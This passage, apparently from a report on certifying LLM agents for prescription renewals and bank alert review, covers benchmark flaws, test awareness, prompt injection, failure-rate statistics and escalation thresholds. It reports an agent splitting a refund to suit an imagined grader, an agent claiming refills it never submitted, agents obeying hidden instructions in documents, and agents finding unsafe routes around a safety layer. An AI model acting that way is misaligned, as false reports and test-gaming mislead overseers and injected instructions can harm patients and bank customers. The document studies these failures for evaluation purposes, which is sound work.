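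Some of that drop may have occurred because "none of the other answers" can make a question harder for people as well. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the two built to reason at length before answering lost the least, so current models may do better. But Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their answers when researchers altered only the formatting or the order of the options.

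Even when the questions are unaltered, exam scores are a poor guide to how useful a model is to patients. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions, but fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

The renewal agent could have a similar weakness, even though it does not choose from a list of diagnoses. It might have learned that requests for a common blood-pressure drug nearly always end in renewal, and so approve one despite a recent kidney result that should prevent it. An agent with this habit would still score well on a test set made up mostly of ordinary requests.

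### Faulty and leaked test items

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 percent of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, later rated it "Flawed".

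Bad checks lower a good agent's score and leaked problems raise a mediocre agent's, so an assessor who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much each fault changed it. Programming is also easy to check, because a program can be run. Medical test items may be harder to get right, because whether a patient should stay on a drug is often a matter of judgement.

Benchmarks for customer-service agents have similar problems. Several banking tests build on τ-bench. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks after a round of corrections, and that its method of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

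Some disputed items reflect a choice about what counts as failure rather than a fault in the item. In one *Bank-World* task, agents failed 31 of 32 attempts at least partly because they overwrote a review note without keeping a statement from the old one. A bank with strict record-keeping rules would also count this as a failure, but a bank whose system saves every earlier version might not. Before using a benchmark as a condition for certification, an assessor should read a sample of the failures, particularly on tasks that every agent fails.

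### The software around the model

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that feeds the model information, manages its memory and carries out its tool calls. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, but a buyer who uses OpenAI's features might reasonably look at the higher one.

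The same thing happens in medicine. Vatanparvar and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.8 but rewrote its instructions and context to encourage clinical screening. Its triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36, while its score for using the tools correctly fell slightly, from 4.41 to 4.32. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 4.41 overall with the new design, higher than Opus 4.8 scored without it. The group designed these changes after studying failures on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to the scoring rules. The second version of *MedAgentBench* also changed the instructions, tools and memory, according to *Medmarks* (2026), which makes its scores hard to compare with those from the first.

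An agent's performance can depend heavily on its access to documents. In a banking version of τ-bench, agents must search about 700 policy documents to find the relevant rules. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published success rate at about 25 percent, rising to about 40 percent when the agent is given the necessary documents from the start. A bank with a poor search tool could therefore get much worse results from a highly rated model than its score suggests.

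A vendor's benchmark score is evidence of how the model performs in the vendor's harness. If the hospital or bank uses a different harness, the assessor has to run the test again.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested might behave differently in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may have closed that gap.

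Recognising a test does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Rupawalla found one small case of such a change while developing *Bank-World*. An agent built on Gemini had to refund $204. It considered a single payment, then reasoned that the evaluator would need to see two deposits, and paid $121 and $83 separately. The customer lost nothing, but the agent had split the payment to suit a grading rule it had imagined. In another development run, an agent described an email as "likely planted" and raised the possibility that the task was a trap.

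Rupawalla removed the most obvious clues that the agents were being tested and ran the tests again. In one task, agents speculated about the evaluation in both successful and failed attempts, so there is no sign that suspicion reliably improved their scores. The danger for a certifier is that an agent reviewing bank alerts could read every case carefully in the test, then take shortcuts on the thousandth routine alert in real use. An assessor cannot rule this out by reading the agent's reasoning, because an agent may not write down everything that influences it. It helps to use test cases that look exactly like ordinary work and to compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its logs from real use.

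### Hidden instructions and determined attackers

Most users in benchmarks are honest, but a bank's agent also has to read what dishonest people send. A patient's letter or a money launderer's invoice could contain a hidden instruction. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that this can work because LLMs do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are supposed to examine. Their survey describes a test with 1,054 cases in which an agent based on GPT-4 followed the hidden instruction about a quarter of the time, and more often when the attacker reinforced it. GPT-4 is an old model, so we can infer little about current agents from this figure, but the weakness remains.

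Attackers can also lie to an agent. In *FraudBench* (2026), a caller tries to persuade a banking agent to do something unsafe, and the right response may be to refuse, to escalate or to leave a fraud control in place. Benchmarks that reward an agent for completing customers' requests do not measure whether it can resist such callers, and an agent trained to do well on them might comply too readily.

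A low average success rate for attacks can hide a serious weakness. If an assessor tries 100 different hidden instructions on the alert agent and one works, the average is 1 percent. But if that instruction works every time, a launderer who discovers it can use it in every invoice. The average also covers only the attacks the assessor tried, and a launderer can keep improving the best one.

Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be

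1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300. A launderer who controls many accounts could make that many attempts, especially if a failed one has no consequences.

An assessor can make a narrower claim about how much effort the agent withstood, such as that skilled testers who knew its defences tried for two weeks and failed to make it close a case. Where an action must never happen, this claim cannot replace restricting the agent's credentials.

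Tests with hostile input also have to check whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that refuses everything is safe from manipulation and useless. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, describe a study on τ-bench in which a safety layer blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents nevertheless completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low. Their measure is still a good one for a certifier to adopt:

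safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule / all tasks

For the alert agent, refusing a suspicious request and escalating it would count as completing the task correctly.

### What a cheap test can settle

Assessors should still use benchmarks. With them, an assessor can run thousands of cases quickly without putting a patient or customer at risk, and repeat them after every change to the agent. Ye and colleagues value benchmarks for exposing failures early and tracking progress. A hospital can also use the same cases to compare two products under equal conditions, which would be difficult with real patients.

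Benchmark results are most convincing when an agent fails, because simulated patients are generally easier to deal with than real ones and test environments have fewer broken connections and missing records. An agent that reports submitting refills it never submitted, as Qwen3-Next-80B did, should not renew prescriptions, and a hospital does not need a clinical trial to establish that. Rupawalla similarly concludes from the banking results that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised.

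An agent can still fail because the test is flawed, as the OpenAI audit showed, or because it was run in a harness that the hospital would never use. The assessor should therefore read the log before rejecting an agent.

### What a standard could demand

A standard could start by keeping the test scenarios hidden and replacing them regularly. Rupawalla keeps the *Bank-World* tasks private to prevent leaks, but this stops outsiders from checking them for faults. Vatanparvar and colleagues publish their software, which generates new patients each time, so developers cannot memorise the answers but can still tune an agent to the published scoring rules. A certification body could combine the two approaches by keeping current scenarios secret, letting independent experts audit them, and publishing each set after retiring it.

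The scenarios should include pairs of cases that differ only in a few details. In some pairs, the difference should change the decision. For example, the assessor gives the renewal agent two almost identical requests, one with normal kidney function and one with a recent decline, and checks that it treats them differently. In other pairs, only irrelevant details differ, such as the order of the medicines or the patient's spelling, and the decision should stay the same. An agent that passes the original case but fails the altered version should not get credit for either.

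Some test cases should come from the hospital or bank where the agent will be used. Past renewal requests and closed alerts contain local abbreviations, gaps and unusual customers that an outside test writer would not think of, and a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Past decisions are an unreliable answer key because an analyst may have closed an alert on real laundering, so experts would need to review the cases again without seeing the original decisions. The number of cases needed depends on the error rate stated in the certificate. Results from one bank's alerts would not be comparable with results from another's.

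Finally, the certificate should state how the test differed from the deployment. For a renewal agent whose vendor relies on *PatientAgentBench*, the statement might look like this:

| | In the benchmark | In the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | An LLM with one fixed personality per conversation | People who may forget or hide something |
| Records | An invented profile with a list of medicines | A dispensing log or health record with gaps |
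| Requests | Mostly symptoms; a quarter concern medicines | Renewals of listed drugs |
| Difficulty | Two-thirds complicated cases, by design | Whatever the clinic receives |
| Software | A general-purpose harness with 15 tools | The vendor's own harness, connected to the clinic's systems |

For each row, a certifier would need either to get further evidence or to limit the certificate's claims. Rerunning the scenarios in the vendor's harness would address the gap in the last row with little effort. The gap in the first row can be closed only by a study with real patients.

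The value of a good score also depends on the tier. At T0 and T1, where a person carries out or requests every step, it could supply most of the evidence that the agent's answers are accurate. At T2, it could show that the agent is good enough to start work under a doctor or analyst who checks each case. At T3, the agent settles cases that may go unreviewed, so a good score should qualify it only for a supervised trial.

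## How many trials a failure-rate claim needs

A small test cannot show that serious errors are rare, even if every test case matches the deployment. A renewal agent that gets one renewal in 1,000 dangerously wrong has a 90 percent chance of passing 100 test cases without a mistake. The minimum number of cases an assessor needs depends on the failure rate that the certificate claims.

### What a clean record rules out

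Suppose an agent fails in a share p of cases, and a failure in one case has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would have made such a record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The 95 percent means that an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test by luck one time in 20. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95 percent chance of being better than the limit, because that chance also depends on how good such agents tend to be.

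In the first phase of Utah's pilot, physicians review renewals for 250 patients. If they find no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2 percent, or about one bad renewal in 84. That limit applies only to the mix of drugs those patients took, and some of the 192 drugs on the list may have come up once or not at all. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Finding no errors in a class would support the 1.2 percent limit for that class.

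Lower rates take far more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Much shorter records can look convincing. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that frees an agent from review after ten clean approvals, and calculates that the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 percent. Safety benchmarks can also be too small. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 percent chance of giving no harmful responses on a set of 313 prompts. Even the largest set the paper reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, was too small to rule out that rate.

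The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If physicians spot only half of the agent's errors, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent after 250 renewals with no detected errors, which is twice the original limit.

### When a trial fails

After one failure in n trials, the upper limit is the value of p at which one failure or none would be only 5 percent likely:

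(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so n ≈ 4.74/p

A second failure raises the requirement to about 6.3/p.

A standard that allows no failures will reject many good agents. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The agent fails a tenth as often as the limit allows, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A longer test that allowed one failure would reject such an agent less often.

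An assessor who wants the longer test has to choose it in advance. Planning 2,995 trials and then extending the test to about 4,740 after one failure gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Testing in stages is otherwise sensible, and *CORE-RL* (2026), which calculates test sizes for a simulated robot, recommends adding trials only while certification still looks achievable. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a stricter kind of limit that remains valid however often the assessor checks the results, but it needs somewhat more trials.

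If the developer repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

### Why related cases count for less

Writing thousands of cases is expensive, so an assessor might write 32 scenarios and produce ten variants of each by changing names, dates and the order of medicines. If the agent passes all 320 and the variants are independent, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.9 percent. But an agent that passes one variant of a scenario will probably pass the other nine. If only the scenarios count as independent, the assessor has 32 trials, and the limit is 8.9 percent.

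The truth usually lies somewhere in between. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 320 trials are worth about 58, and the limit is about 5 percent. A clean record cannot reveal the correlation, since there are no failures to compare, so a cautious assessor would count the scenarios.

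Real cases can be related too, as when 250 renewals all come from one clinic and share its record system and note-writing habits. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the risk from agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that statistical certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can change the certified figure substantially.

A bank might also try to lower the failure rate by having a second model check every closure. It would have to test the two models together, as one system, because their mistakes are probably not independent. If each model missed 1 percent of bad closures and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1 in 10,000. But a case that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the other. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993)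 describes experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The *Bank-World* results used pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if all k attempts succeed. A more lenient measure, pass@k, requires only one success. If an agent's chance of success on each attempt is s, then

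pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999 percent, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59 percent. Pass@5 is useful for work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the best. A hospital should look at pass^5, because a patient gets only one renewal decision.

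Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much agents vary from run to run. The Princeton group ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Outcomes varied between runs even though the group had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, where the provider allowed it.

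Their measure of consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that fails every time is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

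Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability also includes resistance to faults and rewording, and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. It improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on the general tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks. The drop between one attempt and eight in *Bank-World*, which tested more recent models, also suggests low consistency.

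These experiments are large enough to show inconsistency but too small to certify that an agent is reliable. A perfect score on 26 independent tasks would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 percent. Five runs of one task without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent on that task. The same limit applies to the five repetitions that *AgentStripes* requires.

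Running one renewal request 1,000 times shows how reliably the agent handles that request, but it shows little about how the agent would handle a patient with a different history, so repeated runs can't replace new cases. Repetition is most useful for distinguishing occasional errors from consistent ones. If the agent overlooks a kidney result in one run out of ten, a second run might catch the mistake, but if it overlooks the result every time, the developer has to change the agent.

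### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software decades ago. Aviation authorities wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this target is less extreme than it seems, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

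In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing for such a rate would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

The two NASA researchers also considered whether testers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But failures become rarer as a program improves, so finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

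Butler and Finelli's calculation allows an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. An LLM agent for renewals or alerts is closer to this exception than to a flight-control system, because an assessor can run thousands of past cases in a day. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each answer is right. If a clinician needs five minutes per renewal, checking 29,956 cases takes about 2,500 hours.

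Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for some time without failing should give it a 50 percent chance of running for as long again before it fails. After 3,000 renewals without a failure, such an observer should give roughly even odds that the next 3,000 will also have none.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. But as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test software works and the answer key is correct. For the renewal agent, a few wrong answers in the key could matter more than another 10,000 cases.

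### Getting below what testing can show

The most effective response is to make the dangerous failure impossible or confine it to a small group of cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* does this for ordinary software by proving that most inputs are safe and sampling only the rest. If the remaining inputs make up a share w of all cases, and the system fails on a share p_R of them, the overall failure rate is w × p_R.

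Suppose a wrong renewal could cause severe harm in only 2 percent of requests, because the most dangerous drugs are not on the list. To keep severe errors below 1 in 10,000 requests overall, the error rate within this group must be below 1 in 200. Showing this takes 598 cases from the group with no severe errors, compared with 29,956 if the cases are drawn from all requests.

The saving depends on the other 98 percent being harmless. If a supposedly safe drug interacts badly with a new prescription, none of the 598 cases will reveal it. The cases must also be typical of the group. An assessor who writes harder cases will find faults sooner but cannot estimate the real failure rate from the results.

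Engineers can prove simpler things about the software around an LLM, such as that a credential cannot be used to close a case, but no one can prove that the LLM will always make the right decision. Dantas and colleagues found that checks on an agent's actions as it runs guarantee only single steps or short sequences, so a task can still go wrong even if each step is permitted.

Evidence from before the test, such as a developer's record with similar products, can also help, but Littlewood and Strigini show why it usually helps only a little. If ten earlier products all met their targets, an observer who began with no opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance, or about 92 percent, of meeting its own. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is large when the target is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

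In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the premise that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the chance that the agent always fails, so the probability of failure on the next case is about 1 percent. A short test without failures would rule out an agent that always fails, and the test and the expert's opinion together would support a stronger claim than either alone. The expert still needs good reasons for the original confidence, but few people have long experience with LLM agents.

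A certifier can also set different targets for different harms. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that makes a minor error in 1 percent of cases therefore has the same risk as one that makes a severe error in 0.25 percent. A hospital would not regard these as equal if the minor error is an unnecessary question and the severe one is a dangerous renewal. Separate limits for each severity level would avoid this problem and let the assessor spend most of the testing budget on severe errors.

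### Which rates are testable for the two agents

| Claim | Clean trials needed | Can a test establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 proposed renewals are unsafe | 299 | Yes, at one hospital |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals are unsafe | 2,995 | Yes, with about 250 hours of expert checking |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals risk severe harm | 29,956, or 598 from a proven 2 percent of requests | Only with pooled or targeted cases |
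| The alert agent wrongly closes fewer than 1 in 100 alerts on real laundering | 299 alerts on real laundering | Yes, if the bank has enough confirmed cases |
| The alert agent wrongly closes fewer than 1 in 1,000 such alerts | 2,995 alerts on real laundering | Probably only by pooling cases from several banks |
| Either agent takes a prohibited action less than once in a million cases | About 3 million | No; the bank or hospital must block the action |

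The hours assume five minutes per case, and the feasibility judgements are estimates. Only cases the agent settles itself count as trials of its unsupervised decisions. If the agent escalates a fifth of renewal requests, an assessor needs about 3,750 requests to get 2,995 trials.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a realistic target for testing the renewal agent, but it may not be low enough. At that rate, an agent that issues 100,000 renewals a year would issue 100 unsafe ones. A regulator should decide how many unsafe renewals it would accept in a year and set the rate from that number. If it would accept ten, the rate is 1 in 10,000, and a single clinic is unlikely to have enough cases to show that the agent meets it.

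For the alert agent, the assessor should count only alerts on real laundering as trials. If 5 percent of alerts concern real laundering, an agent that closed every alert would be wrong only 5 percent of the time but would miss every launderer. At that rate, a random sample would need about 6,000 alerts to contain 299 on real laundering. Taking confirmed cases from the bank's files is quicker, but those files contain only the cases analysts caught, and the agent may do worse on the ones they missed. Even a good sample covers only past customers, and launderers can study how the agent behaves and change tactics.

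Prohibited actions need separate treatment. One of the floors Hsu and colleagues propose is that the alert agent never attempts to close a case. If the agent makes no such attempt in 3,000 test cases, the test shows only that the attempt rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The certificate should therefore report "no attempts in 3,000 trials" and reserve "cannot" for actions that the agent's credentials block.

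## When the agent may act alone and when it must hand over

An agent that makes too many errors overall could still be safe if it handed a person the cases it was likely to get wrong. The freer renewal and alert agents both depend on this. Confidence-bounded action lets an agent act alone only when its estimated chance of being right exceeds a set threshold. Mandatory escalation always sends certain actions and situations to a person, however confident the agent is.

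### From a confidence score to a threshold

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. A developer can also run the same case several times and count how often the answers agree, or use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for single answers, while an agent works through many steps and depends on tools that can also be wrong.

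The assessor then checks calibration: among renewals with a score of 90 percent, about 90 percent should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the assessor groups cases with similar scores and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and n is the total. Ye and colleagues caution that the result depends on how the assessor draws the groups, and that a different grouping can change which of two models looks better.

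Suppose an agent gets 96 percent of renewals right and gives each one a confidence score of 96 percent. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which renewals a doctor should see. The assessor therefore also has to measure how well the scores separate correct decisions from wrong ones, usually with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

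If the scores do rank errors, a higher threshold lowers the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the agent handles itself. It also lowers coverage, the share of cases the agent handles. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 past renewals that experts have checked.

| Agent acts alone above | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 cases (100%) | 40 | 4.0% |
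| 80% confidence | 800 cases (80%) | 16 | 2.0% |
| 90% confidence | 600 cases (60%) | 6 | 1.0% |
| 95% confidence | 400 cases (40%) | 2 | 0.5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the scores could not rank cases by likelihood of error, the selective risk would stay near 4 percent at every threshold, and handing over more cases would only create more work.

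If a hospital picks the 95 percent threshold because it looks best in this table, that result may be partly luck. The hospital should therefore choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the selective risk on a separate, held-back set. The size of the held-back set also matters, because two errors in 400 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6 percent.

### What a review costs and what an error costs

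The right threshold depends on the cost of a review, r, and the loss from an error, L. Assume for now that a reviewer catches every error. If the agent's chance of being right is c, letting it act alone has an expected loss of (1 − c)L, and handing the case over costs r. Acting alone is cheaper when

(1 − c)L < r, so c > 1 − r/L

The agent should act alone only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of a review, a kind of rule that Lin and colleagues trace to work by Chow in 1970. If a review costs $5 and a wrong prescription renewal costs $5,000, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.9 percent likely to be right. If the worst likely outcome is a wasted $100, the threshold falls to 95 percent. Using one threshold for all the drugs on a renewal list would therefore be too lax for some and needlessly strict for others.

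Calibration is hardest to verify at the top of the scale. Suppose the agent reports 99.9 percent confidence but is right only 99 percent of the time. This gap barely changes the ECE, yet the expected loss on each case is $50, ten times the cost of a review. To show that the error rate in this group is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs 2,995 error-free cases with scores above the threshold. If one request in five gets such a score, the assessor must collect about 15,000 requests. A model that gives its confidence in whole percentages cannot report 99.9 percent.

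Reviewers also miss errors. If they miss a share m, and introduce no errors of their own, the rule becomes

c > 1 − r / ((1 − m)L)

If the reviewer misses half of the errors, the threshold in the $5,000 example falls to 99.8 percent, because each review prevents less harm. Lin and colleagues describe a more general rule that compares the agent's expected loss with the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Under that rule, an unsure agent should not hand over a case if the reviewer is just as likely to get it wrong.

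Any estimate of a review's downsides should include the harm from delay, such as the doses a patient misses while waiting for a doctor. Handing over is most valuable before an action that nobody can undo. The renewal agent should therefore compare its confidence with the threshold before it sends the prescription, because a later warning may not reach the patient in time.

### A limit on average risk

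Many hospitals would hesitate to put a price on a patient's life. Conformal risk control avoids this by starting from a limit on the average loss, α, and finding a threshold that respects it. *CARE* (2026), which uses the method to check medical summaries, gives the procedure. For the renewal agent, the loss could be 1 when the agent acts alone and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The assessor takes n past cases, called calibration cases, and calculates for each threshold λ

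R⁺(λ) = (total loss at λ + 1) / (n + 1)

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being a failure. The assessor then chooses the lowest threshold at which R⁺(λ) is at most α. The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α, provided that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case.

This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, but the agent will have to hand over more cases if the scores are poor. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs at least 999 calibration cases even if the agent makes no errors. With 10,000 cases, the assessor can accept a threshold that lets through up to nine errors.

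Cases that the agent hands over count as zero loss, so a buyer could easily misread the result. If the agent handles only a fifth of requests, a limit of 0.1 percent across all requests allows an error rate of 0.5 percent among those it handles. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets an assessor might have drawn, so the error rate at one hospital's threshold could exceed the limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a version that limits the selective risk, which is the error rate among handled requests, with a stated chance that the limit fails.

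Kotte also gives a quick check on whether a target is realistic. If the agent would be wrong in a share μ of cases when handling all of them, and μ is above the target α, then

share handed over ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the 1,000 renewals in the table, reducing the error rate from 4 percent to 1 percent requires handing over at least 3 percent of cases. The invented agent had to hand over 40 percent because its scores ranked errors imperfectly and many correct decisions also fell below the threshold.

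Kotte, an independent researcher, tested six open models on extracting information, answering questions and classifying text. At targets of 20 percent error or stricter, the most successful method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. A hospital can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still find that no threshold meets its target. The experiments tested single outputs, so they do not establish how often the method would work for an agent.

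The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the next case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. In 16 tests, Kotte chose a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of them. A hospital could break the assumption by adding a clinic with different patients or by installing a new model. A bank has a harder problem, because launderers can learn which alerts the agent closes and send more transactions like the ones that triggered them. Both agents' thresholds therefore need fresh calibration cases whenever the cases or the model change.

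### Why confidence in each step is not enough

*CARE* and Kotte apply the method to one output at a time. *CORA* (2026) applies it to the actions of an agent that operates a phone, and lets the user set a limit on harmful actions. An agent takes many steps in one task, so small risks add up. If every step has a 99 percent chance of success and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds 82 percent of the time and a 50-step task 61 percent. To succeed at a 20-step task 99.9 percent of the time, the agent would need a 99.995 percent chance of success at each step.

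Independence between steps is usually a poor assumption. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50 percent is a perfectly calibrated score for each, and multiplying the scores gives 25 percent. But the task succeeds 50 percent of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. The step scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can be right in both.

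Overconfidence at each step makes the product too high, while dependence between steps usually makes it too low, because an agent that read the patient's record correctly is more likely to get the later steps right. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence was the larger effect in short chains of questions and that dependence became substantial in longer tasks. They also found that averaging over a whole run could hide overconfidence that appeared only near the end. An assessor should therefore score confidence against the outcome of the whole task, separately at several points in the run.

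Models do not seem to make this adjustment by themselves. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) asked four models, after each step of a derivation, how confident they were in that step and in the derivation so far. The two figures were almost identical, so doubts about earlier steps did not accumulate. Confidence in the derivation so far identified faulty steps with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. Counting the steps scored 0.69 to 0.74, although the test favoured counting because it treated every step after the first error as faulty.

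### How overconfident agents are

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. Other agents made their estimates before the work began.

| Model | Solutions that were correct | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
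|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and seeing the finished solution did not help them identify failures. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns are inconclusive, but they all point the same way. One explanation is that a plausible solution makes the reviewing agent overconfident, while an agent that sees only the task considers possible failures. Estimates made during the work fell as it went on, but by about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones.

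Recalibration can fix part of this. An assessor compares past estimates with results and fits a curve that turns, say, a stated 73 percent into a realistic 35 percent. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But recalibration does not change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and a threshold would still do a poor job of separating good solutions from bad ones. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs improved the ranking for Claude and Gemini, but again too little to rule out chance.

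Asking several models for a second opinion did not solve the problem either. In 87 percent of cases, the three models agreed beforehand on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

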